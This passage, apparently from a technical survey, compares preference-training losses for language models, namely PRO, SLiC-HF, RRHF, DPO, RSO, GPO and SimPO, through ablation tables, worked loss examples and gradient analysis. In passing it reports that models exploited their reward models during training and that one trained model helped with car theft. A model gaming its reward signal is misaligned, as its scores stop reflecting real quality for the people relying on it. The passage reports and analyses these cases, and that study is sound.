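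PRO can also add the model's own responses, which Song and colleagues call self-bootstrapping. They split the training data into parts. Before training on each part, the current model generates a new response to every prompt, and the reward model ranks it among the existing ones. A simple version quickly overfitted the reward model, so the researchers did not allow the new response to rank first, which kept the SFT term from training the model to imitate its own samples.

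Even with this restriction, the results were mixed. Reward fell from 55.35 to 54.20 with two original responses and from 58.72 to 57.44 with Alpaca's, but rose slightly with ChatGPT's, from 67.97 to 68.36. Song and colleagues suspect that self-bootstrapping works only when the underlying model is strong, and that their 1.4-billion-parameter training reward model was too small. RRHF's online runs had also exploited their reward model.

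### What each part contributes

Song and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the mean reward, with BLEU in brackets. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a response shares with a reference text.

| Version | Two responses | Third from Alpaca | Third from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 (21.54) | 58.72 (22.11) | 67.97 (23.07) |
| First contrast only | – | 58.11 (21.10) | 67.75 (22.80) |
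| No temperature | 55.04 (21.41) | 58.40 (21.34) | 68.40 (22.98) |
| No SFT term | 53.25 (9.85) | 59.71 (18.29) | 67.84 (21.84) |
| No SFT term or temperature | 46.17 (5.14) | 32.33 (2.05) | 43.16 (6.25) |

The "first contrast only" row tests PRO's main idea by keeping the contrast between the best response and the others but dropping the one between the second and third. Reward fell by 0.61 points in the Alpaca setting and 0.22 in the ChatGPT setting. Most of PRO's advantage over SFT in the ChatGPT setting therefore came from the first contrast, which is an ordinary softmax loss. The effect might have been larger with rankings of five responses, because rankings of three have only one later contrast to remove.

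Removing the temperature alone made little difference. Reward fell by about 0.3 points in two settings and rose by 0.43 in the ChatGPT setting, where PRO did best. Song and colleagues say the temperature slightly improves performance overall, but these results are also consistent with no benefit when the SFT term is present.

Removing only the SFT term cut BLEU by more than half and reward by two points in the setting with two responses. With Alpaca's responses, BLEU fell less and reward rose to 59.71, above DPO's 59.27. With ChatGPT's responses, both measures barely changed.

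Removing both ruined the text. In the Alpaca setting, BLEU fell to 2.05 and reward fell to 32.33, compared with a reward of 57.66 for SFT. BRIO and Hiss and colleagues' variant of RRHF also failed without an SFT term, but SLiC mostly did not.

Song and colleagues think the temperature prevents this collapse by reducing the penalty on responses that are nearly as good as the best one, and that the SFT term has a similar effect because it gives the best response more weight. Another possible reason follows from the formula. With three responses and unequal reward gaps, the first contrast multiplies the best response's score by a larger number than it does the second response's score. Raising the log-likelihoods of all three responses by the same amount then lowers the loss, so the temperature acts partly like a weak SFT term. This effect disappears with two responses because there is only one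 gap. That fits the results without the SFT term, where BLEU held up much better with three responses than with two, though the added responses may also have helped.

The ablations also show a weakness in the reward scores. On harmlessness prompts in the ChatGPT setting, the version without the SFT term or the temperature had a BLEU of only 5.93 but a reward of 69.61, higher than the 62.96 for full PRO trained on two responses. The same version scored 33.92 on the basic helpfulness prompts. Broken text seldom contains anything dangerous, so a high harmlessness score does not guarantee a usable reply.

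### Human and GPT-4 judgements

Three human annotators and GPT-4 also compared PRO's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. This PRO model had trained only on the original pairs, without responses from Alpaca or ChatGPT. The annotators saw the responses in shuffled order, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders because language models often favour whichever response comes first.

| Judge | Prompts | PRO better | Tie | Dataset response better |
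|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Harmlessness | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| | Helpfulness, basic | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| | Helpfulness, online | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| | Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| | Average | 22.5% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| GPT-4 | Average | 55% | 4.37% | 40.63% |

The human evaluation does not support Song and colleagues' conclusion that both humans and GPT-4 significantly favoured PRO. Annotators called more than half the pairs a tie, and PRO's lead in the rest was 1.25 percentage points. That lead came entirely from one of the four groups of prompts, and PRO lost in two of the others.

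The paper does not state how many prompts the annotators judged. The human evaluation percentages for each group are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 prompts per group, or 80 in all. PRO would then have won 18 comparisons and lost 17. Even with ten times as many prompts, the same proportions would give a split of 180 to 170, which could easily arise by chance.

GPT-4's preference for PRO was stronger, but its percentages are consistent with judging the same 80 prompts twice, which would give PRO 88 wins and 65 losses. Its preference also varied widely between groups of prompts. GPT-4 preferred PRO in 77.5% of comparisons on the basic helpfulness prompts and only 27.5% on the online ones, where the human annotators had also preferred the dataset's responses.

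The human judgements suggest that PRO's responses were about as good as the ones people had chosen in HH-RLHF. That was a modest standard by mid-2023, since Alpaca's replies had already received higher rewards than the chosen ones in the RRHF experiments. The judgements also can't confirm PRO's lead over RRHF and DPO, because the annotators didn't compare PRO with either method.

Song and colleagues give an example of a failure that remained after training. In a conversation from the dataset, a user asks how to steal a car, and the assistant's earlier turn has already agreed to help. The trained model also helps, giving instructions that are harmful in intent and make no mechanical sense. The researchers suggest supervising each turn of a conversation separately, since a ranking of final responses gives the model little information about how to recover from an earlier mistake.

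## The three losses on one example

SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO all start from ranked responses to a prompt, so a single ranking is enough to compare their losses. The table gives the settings from each method's main experiments.

| | SLiC-HF | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | Sequence log-likelihood | Per-token log-likelihood | Per-token log-likelihood |
| What the loss compares | One pair | Every pair in a list | Each response with all the worse ones |
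| Margin | 1 | None | None, but an optional temperature |
| Regularisation target | Author's summary or best sample | Highest-scoring response | Top-ranked response |
| Source of responses | Human comparison data, or eight samples from the fine-tuned model | Four samples from the starting model and two dataset replies | Two dataset replies and up to three from other models |
| Models in memory, if ranking is done first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
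| Passes through the model per prompt | Two per pair, plus one for a separate target | Six | Two to five |

The number of passes affects memory as well as time. RRHF and PRO process all the responses to a prompt in one training step, and Yuan and colleagues list the extra GPU use per prompt as a limitation of RRHF. They fitted only one prompt on each GPU at a time, cut prompts and responses to 192 tokens, and accumulated gradients over eight steps to reach a batch of 64 prompts.

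SLiC-HF needs only one pair in memory at a time, plus the regularisation target, but it repeats work when a prompt supplies several pairs. Training on all seven pairs from a tournament of eight summaries takes 14 passes, not counting any for the target, while a list loss would take eight.

### Loss values

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, which people rank in that order from best to worst.

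| | A (best) | B | C (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Sequence log-likelihood | −30 | −12 | −44 |
| Per-token log-likelihood | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

For SLiC-HF with a margin of 1, the three possible pairs give

$$\begin{aligned}
(A,B):&\quad \max(0,\; 1 + 30 - 12) = 19\\
(A,C):&\quad \max(0,\; 1 + 30 - 44) = 0\\
(B,C):&\quad \max(0,\; 1 + 12 - 44) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Only the pair (A,B) contributes, so the total is 19. The knockout tournament in SLiC-HF-sample-rank may leave some pairs out, but it always includes (A,B) if the judge ranks correctly, because only the best response can knock out the second best.

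RRHF compares the per-token scores without a margin, and all three pairs are in the wrong order:

$$\underbrace{(-1.2 + 1.5)}_{(A,B)} + \underbrace{(-1.1 + 1.5)}_{(A,C)} + \underbrace{(-1.1 + 1.2)}_{(B,C)} = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8$$

PRO exponentiates the same scores, which gives 0.223 for A, 0.301 for B and 0.333 for C. Without the temperature, its two contrasts add up to

$$-\log\frac{0.223}{0.223+0.301+0.333} \;-\; \log\frac{0.301}{0.301+0.333} = 1.35 + 0.74 = 2.09$$

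The three totals are in different units, so 19 is not a worse result than 0.8. What matters is which pairs contribute.

The losses disagree mainly about C, and only because of its length. C has the lowest sequence log-likelihood of the responses, as it should, so SLiC-HF has nothing to correct. But it also has the highest per-token log-likelihood, so RRHF and PRO treat it as the most serious error.

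Models generate text from probabilities that aren't divided by length, and these make C's exact wording extremely unlikely. But almost any particular 40-token text is extremely unlikely, so a low total is poor evidence that the model seldom writes anything like C. C's high per-token score suggests that the model might write similar responses. But a per-token score can also make a long response look good because it contains many predictable words, such as the endings of stock phrases.

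A larger margin changes SLiC-HF's result. Some later runs of the SLiC loss used a margin of 20. A's lead of 14 over C falls short of that, so the pair (A,C) would add 6 to the loss, and (A,B) would add 38.

### Which responses each loss raises and lowers

The gradient of a loss with respect to a score shows how strongly training changes that score and in which direction. Training moves against the gradient, so "push" here means the gradient with its sign reversed, and a positive push raises the score.

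SLiC-HF's hinge loss has a slope of 1 wherever it is above zero, so it pushes A's sequence log-likelihood up and B's down, with a weight of 1 each, and does nothing to C's.

In RRHF, each misordered pair pushes its better response up by 1 and its worse response down by 1. A is the better response in two misordered pairs and C is the worse response in two, so their net pushes are +2 and −2. B is the worse response in (A,B) and the better one in (B,C), so its net push is 0.

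For PRO, write $s_i$ for the per-token score of the response ranked $i$-th out of $n$. Differentiating the loss without the temperature gives

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}}{\partial s_i} = \mathbb{1}[i<n] \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{\min(i,\,n-1)} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The first term is 1 for every response except the last, because each of the others is the better response in one contrast. The sum subtracts the response's share in each contrast where it appears. A appears only in the first contrast, with a share of 0.26, so its push is 1 − 0.26 = +0.74. B has shares of 0.35 and 0.475, so its push is +0.17. C is never the better response, so its first term is 0, and its shares of 0.39 and 0.525 give a push of −0.91.

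The next table shows these pushes, with the push on each token's log-probability in brackets. For RRHF and PRO, the number in brackets is the first number divided by the response's length.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | +1 (+1) | −1 (−1) | 0 (0) |
| RRHF | +2 (+0.10) | 0 (0) | −2 (−0.05) |
| PRO | +0.74 (+0.037) | +0.17 (+0.017) | −0.91 (−0.023) |

The same response B goes down under SLiC-HF, stays put under RRHF and goes up under PRO. All three losses raise A.

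Per-token scores also divide the push on a response among its tokens. RRHF pushes A and C equally hard in opposite directions, but each of C's 40 tokens gets half the push that each of A's 20 tokens gets. Under SLiC-HF, a token's weight does not depend on the length of the response.

Neither hinge loss adjusts its push to how badly a pair is misordered. In RRHF, C's lead of 0.1 over B has the same effect as its lead of 0.4 over A. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that this constant weight can lower the worse response's score too much. PRO's pushes vary with the scores, but only slightly here because the scores are close together.

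### When each loss stops

SLiC-HF's ranking loss reaches zero once every better response leads by the margin, and RRHF's does so once the order is correct, but PRO's never reaches zero.

The table shows how different the first two stopping points are. It gives the final sequence log-likelihood of each response, with the per-token value in brackets, assuming that each token's log-probability can change independently at a rate given by the push on it. It leaves out the regularisation term for now.

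| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −30 (−1.50) | −12 (−1.20) | −44 (−1.10) |
| SLiC-HF loss reaches zero | −17.3 (−0.87) | −18.3 (−1.83) | −44 (−1.10) |
| RRHF ranking loss reaches zero | −24.6 (−1.23) | −12.3 (−1.23) | −49.1 (−1.23) |

A real model would not follow these paths, because the probabilities of its responses depend on the same parameters and the responses often share words. But the endpoints still show which outcomes satisfy each loss.

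SLiC-HF stops with A ahead of B by exactly 1. It has lowered B's score so much that B's per-token score is well below C's, although people ranked B above C. RRHF stops with all three responses at the same per-token score. The model is still about 200,000 times as likely to generate B's exact text as A's, because B has half as many tokens.

RRHF also requires a much smaller change to move A above B. If only A's probability changed, its average token probability (the geometric mean) would have to rise from 22% to 30%. To satisfy SLiC-HF, it would have to reach 58% to offset A being twice as long as B.

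At RRHF's tie, PRO's loss is still $\log 3 + \log 2 = 1.79$, and it pushes A up by 0.67 and C down by 0.83. If further training reversed the original scores, so that A had −1.1, B −1.2 and C −1.5, the loss would be 1.50 and would still push C down by 0.69, compared with 0.91 at the start. A push like this can keep lowering the worse responses long after that is necessary.

Stopping early may not be an advantage. Hiss and colleagues removed the hinge from their RRHF variant, so training kept widening the gap between responses already in the right order. They thought this might make the model overconfident, but found that the hinge gave no consistent improvement on their arithmetic task. This is weak evidence, because the ranking loss as a whole contributed little to accuracy on that task.

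### PRO's temperature

Song and colleagues added the temperature so that PRO would penalise a much worse response more heavily than a slightly worse one. The temperature does not have this effect in the first contrast of the example.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2, B at 1.5 and C at 0, so B is 0.5 below A and C is 2 below. The temperature turns these gaps into multipliers, so the first contrast multiplies B's log-likelihood by 0.5 and C's by 2. A gets the larger multiplier, 2.

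| First contrast | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Multiplier × per-token score | −3.0 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Share after exponentiating | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Push on the score | +1.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |

B gets a larger downward push than C, although C's reward is four times as far below A's as B's is. Without the temperature, the first contrast pushes C down more, by 0.39 compared with 0.35 for B. The temperature is meant to strengthen this order, but in this example it reverses it.

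The reason is that log-likelihoods are negative. For a worse response with reward gap $g$ and score $s$, the size of the downward push is

$$\frac{g\, e^{-g|s|}}{Z}$$

where $Z$, the denominator of the contrast, is the same for every response in it. The gap appears twice. As a factor in front it increases the push, as intended. In the exponent it makes the response's share smaller, as though the model already gave that response a very low probability. For small gaps the first effect wins, but the numerator peaks at $g = 1/|s|$ and then falls. C's score of −1.1 puts the peak at a gap of 0.91, so a gap of 2 is well past it.

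The second contrast, between B and C, corrects this. It multiplies both scores by 1.5 and pushes B up by 0.81 and C down by the same amount. Adding the two contrasts gives +1.86 for A, +0.42 for B and −1.12 for C, which is the right order again. The loss is 2.66 + 0.77 = 3.43.

With the temperature, these pushes no longer sum to zero. Raising all three per-token scores by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.11, which indicates the size of the SFT-like effect that PRO's ablations suggest.

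The reversal depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward in the example by ten would shrink the gaps to 0.05 and 0.2, and the first contrast would then push C down 3.4 times as hard as B. Song and colleagues passed their evaluation reward model's scores through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, to avoid extreme values. Doing the same to the training rewards would keep every gap below 1. Among responses with equal per-token scores above −1 (an average token probability above 37%), the push would then always grow with the gap.

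Equal rewards are another problem, because the temperature is one divided by the reward gap, which is zero for a tie. Code that multiplies by the gap instead avoids dividing by zero, but a tied response then gets no gradient from that contrast.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, by Liu and colleagues, writes all three losses in a common notation but reverses the sign of PRO's reward gap, subtracting the better response's reward from the worse one's. Every temperature would then be negative, so the loss as printed would lower A and raise C in this example.

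### The size of the SFT term

The balance between the SFT term and the ranking loss depends heavily on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens. A sum gives every target token an upward push of 1, and an average divides that push by the target's length. RRHF's printed formula has a sum, but deep learning libraries commonly average by default.

The table compares the pushes on each token of A, assuming that A is the SFT target. For PRO, it uses the loss without the temperature and an SFT weight of 0.2, the value prescribed for three responses.

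| | Ranking loss | SFT loss, summed | SFT loss, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 1 | $\lambda$ | $\lambda/20$ |
| RRHF | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| PRO | 0.037 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

As printed, RRHF's formula sums the SFT term over tokens, which makes that term push A ten times as hard as the ranking loss does. If the SFT term is averaged over tokens instead, the ranking loss pushes twice as hard as the SFT term. In PRO, the same change takes the ranking loss from about five times weaker than the SFT term to almost four times stronger. Song and colleagues define PRO's SFT term only as the negative log-likelihood of the top response, which would normally mean a sum.

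The balance between the two terms matters more than their absolute sizes, because optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for language models, largely cancel out the overall scale of the gradients but not this balance.

We can follow the pushes in RRHF again, this time with the SFT term included, to see the effect on the other responses. With the summed version, A rises so quickly that it passes both B and C when C has fallen only from −1.10 to about −1.12, so most of the correction comes from imitating A. With the averaged version, C falls to −1.20 before A catches up with it. The same printed ranking loss can therefore lower the worst response substantially or barely change it.

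Averaging the SFT loss over a 20-token target, instead of summing it, changes the balance between the two losses as much as multiplying the ranking loss by 20. Ranking weights of 10 and 100 made RRHF worse, so the choice between a sum and an average could well decide whether a rerun succeeds. Comparing published RRHF results requires knowing which one the code used.

SLiC-HF avoids this dependence on length if its SFT loss is summed over tokens, because its ranking loss also uses whole-sequence likelihoods. The balance is then 1 to $\lambda$ for a response of any length. Zhao and colleagues do not report the $\lambda$ they used for SLiC-HF, so the balance in their experiments is unknown. If the SFT target is the post author's summary instead of A, the SFT term raises A's likelihood only indirectly, through whatever the two texts have in common.

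*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* reports that even RRHF's original ranking-loss weight of 1 can do substantial harm on reasoning problems, and concludes that the best weight varies by task. It attributes the harm to the ranking loss lowering the probability of the worse responses too much. If so, the weight should matter less when those responses really are bad.

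## DPO and the comparisons that followed, 2023 to 2026

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) came out in May 2023, the same month as SLiC-HF, and soon became more popular. Like SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO, it trains a language model on preferences with an ordinary differentiable loss. Those three methods score a response by its likelihood, while DPO scores it by how much that likelihood has changed since training began.

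### From the RLHF objective to DPO

RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward after a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known exact solution to this problem. For any reward function $r$, the best model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

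The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta = 1$, two extra points of reward make that factor 7.4 times as large. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. There are far too many possible responses to compute that sum, so the formula is hard to use directly. But rearranging it gives the reward:

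$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. With the model under training in place of the optimal one, what remains is the change in each response's sequence log-likelihood relative to the reference model:

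$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \ell_\theta(y \mid x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is the logistic loss with $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$ as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this score an implicit reward because the language model also serves as the reward model.

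At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so DPO gives every response a score of zero, however long or unusual it is. In the previous section's example, responses A, B and C began with sequence log-likelihoods of −30, −12 and −44, but under DPO each pair starts with a loss of 0.69. Suppose training raises A to −27 and lowers B to −14. With $\beta = 0.1$, A now scores 0.3 and B −0.2, so the implied probability that A is better is 62% and the loss is 0.47. DPO does not require the better response to become the more probable one, and the model is still about 440,000 times as likely to generate B's exact text as A's. SLiC-HF's hinge loss compares these likelihoods directly, so it would be 14 for the same pair.

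The DPO loss gradient with respect to each sequence log-likelihood has magnitude $\beta/2$ at the start of training. It approaches $\beta$ when the implicit reward scores the worse response much higher, and zero when it scores the better response much higher. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. SLiC's hinge loss also lacks this weighting, but its gradient is zero once the better response leads by the margin.

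Ideally, the reference model is the one that generated the responses in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues run SFT on the preferred responses and use the resulting model as the reference.

### SLiC's hinge on DPO's scores

DPO and SLiC-HF differ in both the score and the shape of the loss, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Liu and colleagues separated the two in the September 2023 paper that also retested SLiC-HF with independent judges. They put SLiC's hinge on DPO's scores:

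$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \gamma\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The margin is $1/\gamma$, or 20 at their setting of $\gamma = 0.05$. With that margin, the original hinge would require A's lead over B to grow by 38 but its lead over C by only 6, because C starts out much less probable than A. With the reference model, both leads must grow by 20.

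Liu and colleagues tested each loss on three sources of pairs. Two were the sources from SLiC-HF: the human comparisons, and samples from the fine-tuned model labelled by an 11-billion-parameter judge. The third source was new and gave the paper its method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO). DPO tries to estimate the optimal model from preference pairs, and statistically those pairs should come from the optimal model itself. That model doesn't exist yet, but a judge can help to imitate it:

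1. The fine-tuned model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the judge gives each a reward.
2. The algorithm accepts a response with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted.
3. It stops at eight accepted responses, which the judge then compares in pairs.

At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.5, a response that scores one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the top-scoring responses, and with a very large $\beta$ it accepts everything.

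The table gives win rates against the target text for a T5 model with 770 million parameters, with the prompted PaLM 2-L as judge.

| Task | Loss | Human pairs | Samples from fine-tuned model | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Hinge, no reference (SLiC) | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| | Hinge with reference | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| | Logistic with reference (DPO) | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
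| Dialogue | Hinge, no reference (SLiC) | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| | Hinge with reference | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| | Logistic with reference (DPO) | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |

With human pairs, adding the reference model to the hinge loss raised scores by six or seven points on each task, while replacing the hinge with a logistic loss raised them by about one. With the model's own samples, adding the reference model gained only one or two points on Reddit summaries but five or six on dialogue. The source of the pairs mattered most on dialogue, where switching from human pairs to the model's own labelled samples added 13 to 16 points under every loss.

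The result depends on which versions one compares. DPO as first published trained directly on human comparisons, while SLiC-HF's recommended version built comparisons from its own samples. These versions score about the same on Reddit (67.7% and 67.3%), and SLiC-HF scores nearly seven points higher on dialogue. DPO's loss scores higher on both tasks only when both methods use the same data.

The ranking of the losses also depended on the judge. On Reddit, the original hinge loss beat the other two under both trained reward models and lost to both under PaLM 2-L, whatever the source of the pairs. Liu and colleagues saw this split as a sign of exploitation by the original hinge. The second reward model may share the first one's biases, since both were trained on the same comparisons. On dialogue, the original hinge came last under all three judges.

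Human ratings also showed no clear difference between the hinge and logistic losses when both used a reference model. With RSO samples, the logistic loss averaged 4.02 out of 5 on Reddit and the hinge loss 3.97. On dialogue, the hinge loss averaged 3.60 and the logistic loss 3.37. But raters compared the three data sources within each loss, never the two losses side by side, so the dialogue gap could be due to more generous raters for the hinge loss. The data source had a larger effect. On Reddit, raters chose DPO trained on RSO samples as best for 48% of posts, DPO trained on human pairs for 21%, and DPO trained on ordinary samples for 10%. PaLM 2-L had instead rated ordinary samples slightly ahead of human pairs.

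The source of the training pairs still mattered on one task with a larger model. For an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained with DPO's loss, the win rate on dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2-L, rose from 52.8% with human pairs to 66.8% with ordinary samples and 70.3% with RSO samples. On Reddit, the win rates for the three sources were within a point of one another, at 85% to 86%.

All nine combinations for the smaller model used the same $\gamma$. This keeps the comparison simple, but that value may not suit every loss equally well.

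### Hinge, logistic and squared losses as one family

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), extended this idea to a whole family of losses. They treat learning from preferences as a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one a person chose. The model's prediction depends on how much the preferred response has gained on the other since training began:

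$$\rho_\theta = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$$

Any convex function $f(\beta\rho_\theta)$ that slopes downwards at zero then gives a usable loss. Three such losses were already in use, including the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

| Method | Loss | What happens as $\rho_\theta$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho_\theta})$ | The push weakens but never stops |
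| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta\rho_\theta)$ | The push stops at $\rho_\theta = 1/\beta$ |
| IPO | $(\beta\rho_\theta - 1)^2$ | Beyond $1/\beta$, the push reverses |

The "SLiC" in this table has a reference model and lacks the SFT term, so it is the hinge loss from the RSO paper, not SLiC-HF as published. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the omission of the SFT term.

DPO's derivation works for every loss in the family, not just the logistic loss. The model that minimises a given loss is also the optimal RLHF model for a reward function fitted with that loss. This result requires exact minimisation, which real training does not achieve, but it gives the hinge loss (with a reference model) the same kind of theoretical support as DPO.

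The family members differ in how firmly they hold the model near the reference. If the data always prefer one response to another, the logistic loss can keep falling as the gap between them grows without limit, whatever the value of $\beta$. The other two losses keep the gap finite. Near the starting point, a Taylor expansion shows the same trade-off for the smooth losses:

$$f(\beta\rho_\theta) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho_\theta + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 \rho_\theta^2$$

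The linear term rewards separating the responses, and the quadratic term penalises moving away from the reference model. The ratio of $|f''(0)|$ to $|f'(0)|$ measures the relative strength of the penalty. It is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same relative penalty. The expansion does not work for the hinge because the hinge is a straight line around zero.

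This penalty also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF because it applies only to the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is measured on what the model currently generates. When Tang and colleagues trained models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the two measures rose and fell together while the model stayed close to its starting point, but much less so once it had moved further away. Including a reference model in the loss therefore does not guarantee that the trained model will stay close to it.

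Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to serve as the "golden" judge of summaries. They then trained models with six losses, including the logistic, hinge and squared ones, over a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps each, testing every 2,000 steps. As the models' KL divergence from their starting point grew, quality first rose and then fell. Researchers had already measured this over-optimisation in RLHF, and here it also appeared in training on a fixed dataset. All six losses produced similar curves, which peaked at similar quality and KL divergence.

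The squared loss and a truncated version of it performed best with $\beta$ near 1, while most of the others, including the hinge, performed best near 10. Testing every loss at the same $\beta$ could therefore make equally good losses look unequal. A second evaluation, in which a prompted PaLM 2 model compared summaries on 2,000 examples, again showed similar peak performance across the losses, so choosing $\beta$ well mattered more than choosing the loss.

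### RRHF and SLiC-HF on chat models

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the original versions of RRHF and SLiC-HF, which use no reference model, a harder test. It compares Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), the method it introduces, with eight other preference-training methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, much stronger models than the early papers had used.

In the two "Base" settings, Meng and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and then trained on preference pairs from another public dataset, UltraFeedback. The two "Instruct" settings started from the developers' own chat models. Each of these models wrote five responses to every prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst as the training pair. The responses therefore came from the model being trained, as in SLiC-HF-sample-rank.

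The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Setting | SFT | RRHF | SLiC-HF | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral Base | 8.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| | Mistral Instruct | 17.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
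| | Llama 3 Base | 6.2% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| | Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 35.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral Base | 1.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| | Mistral Instruct | 12.6% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| | Llama 3 Base | 3.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| | Llama 3 Instruct | 22.3% | 26.5% | 26.2% | 30.5% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

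RRHF and SLiC-HF improved on SFT in all eight rows, and neither was consistently better than the other. DPO beat both in seven. The exception was Mistral Instruct on Arena-Hard, where both scored about two points higher than DPO. The gap was largest for Llama 3 Instruct, where DPO led SLiC-HF by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.

Length explains little of that gap, because DPO led by ten points even before the length correction (37.9% to 27.5%). For Mistral Instruct, the uncorrected win rates of RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO were nearly identical, at 24.8%, 24.6% and 24.9%.

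Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines extensively. They tried four learning rates for every method, four SFT weights for RRHF and SLiC-HF, four margins for SLiC-HF, and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. If they tried every combination, SLiC-HF had 64 runs per setting and DPO only 12. But the ranges may not have suited the older methods. SLiC-HF's margin went no higher than 2, while SLiC had used 10 for short summaries and the RSO paper 20. In a 300-token reply, a margin of 2 is an average log-probability lead of less than 0.007 per token.

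The problem for RRHF was instead the weight on its SFT term, which was never below 0.1. If the code summed that term over tokens, as the printed formula does, then in a 300-token reply its gradient on each token would be 30 times that of the ranking loss, and RRHF would be little more than SFT on the preferred response. The experiment also gave RRHF only two responses per prompt, although the method was built to rank more and five were available in the Instruct settings.

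### What SimPO's own loss shows about RRHF

SimPO scores responses by per-token log-likelihood, exactly as RRHF does, and has no reference model either:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a target margin. SimPO differs from the pairwise form of RRHF by adding this margin, replacing the hinge with a logistic curve, and dropping the SFT term. It beat RRHF by 7 to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the score they share can't explain RRHF's weaker results.

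Meng and colleagues removed parts of SimPO to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the RRHF and DPO results for comparison.

| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| No target margin ($\gamma = 0$) | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| No division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% |

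Without its margin, SimPO still led RRHF by more than five points in both settings. The remaining differences are the shape of the loss and RRHF's SFT term. SimPO's logistic loss keeps pushing two responses apart after RRHF's hinge loss has stopped, so RRHF may stop too early. An overly strong SFT term could also explain the gap.

Removing the division by length hurt performance the most, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. Without that division, the score is the raw sequence log-likelihood, as in SLiC-HF. The summaries from SLiC-HF-direct had also kept getting longer.

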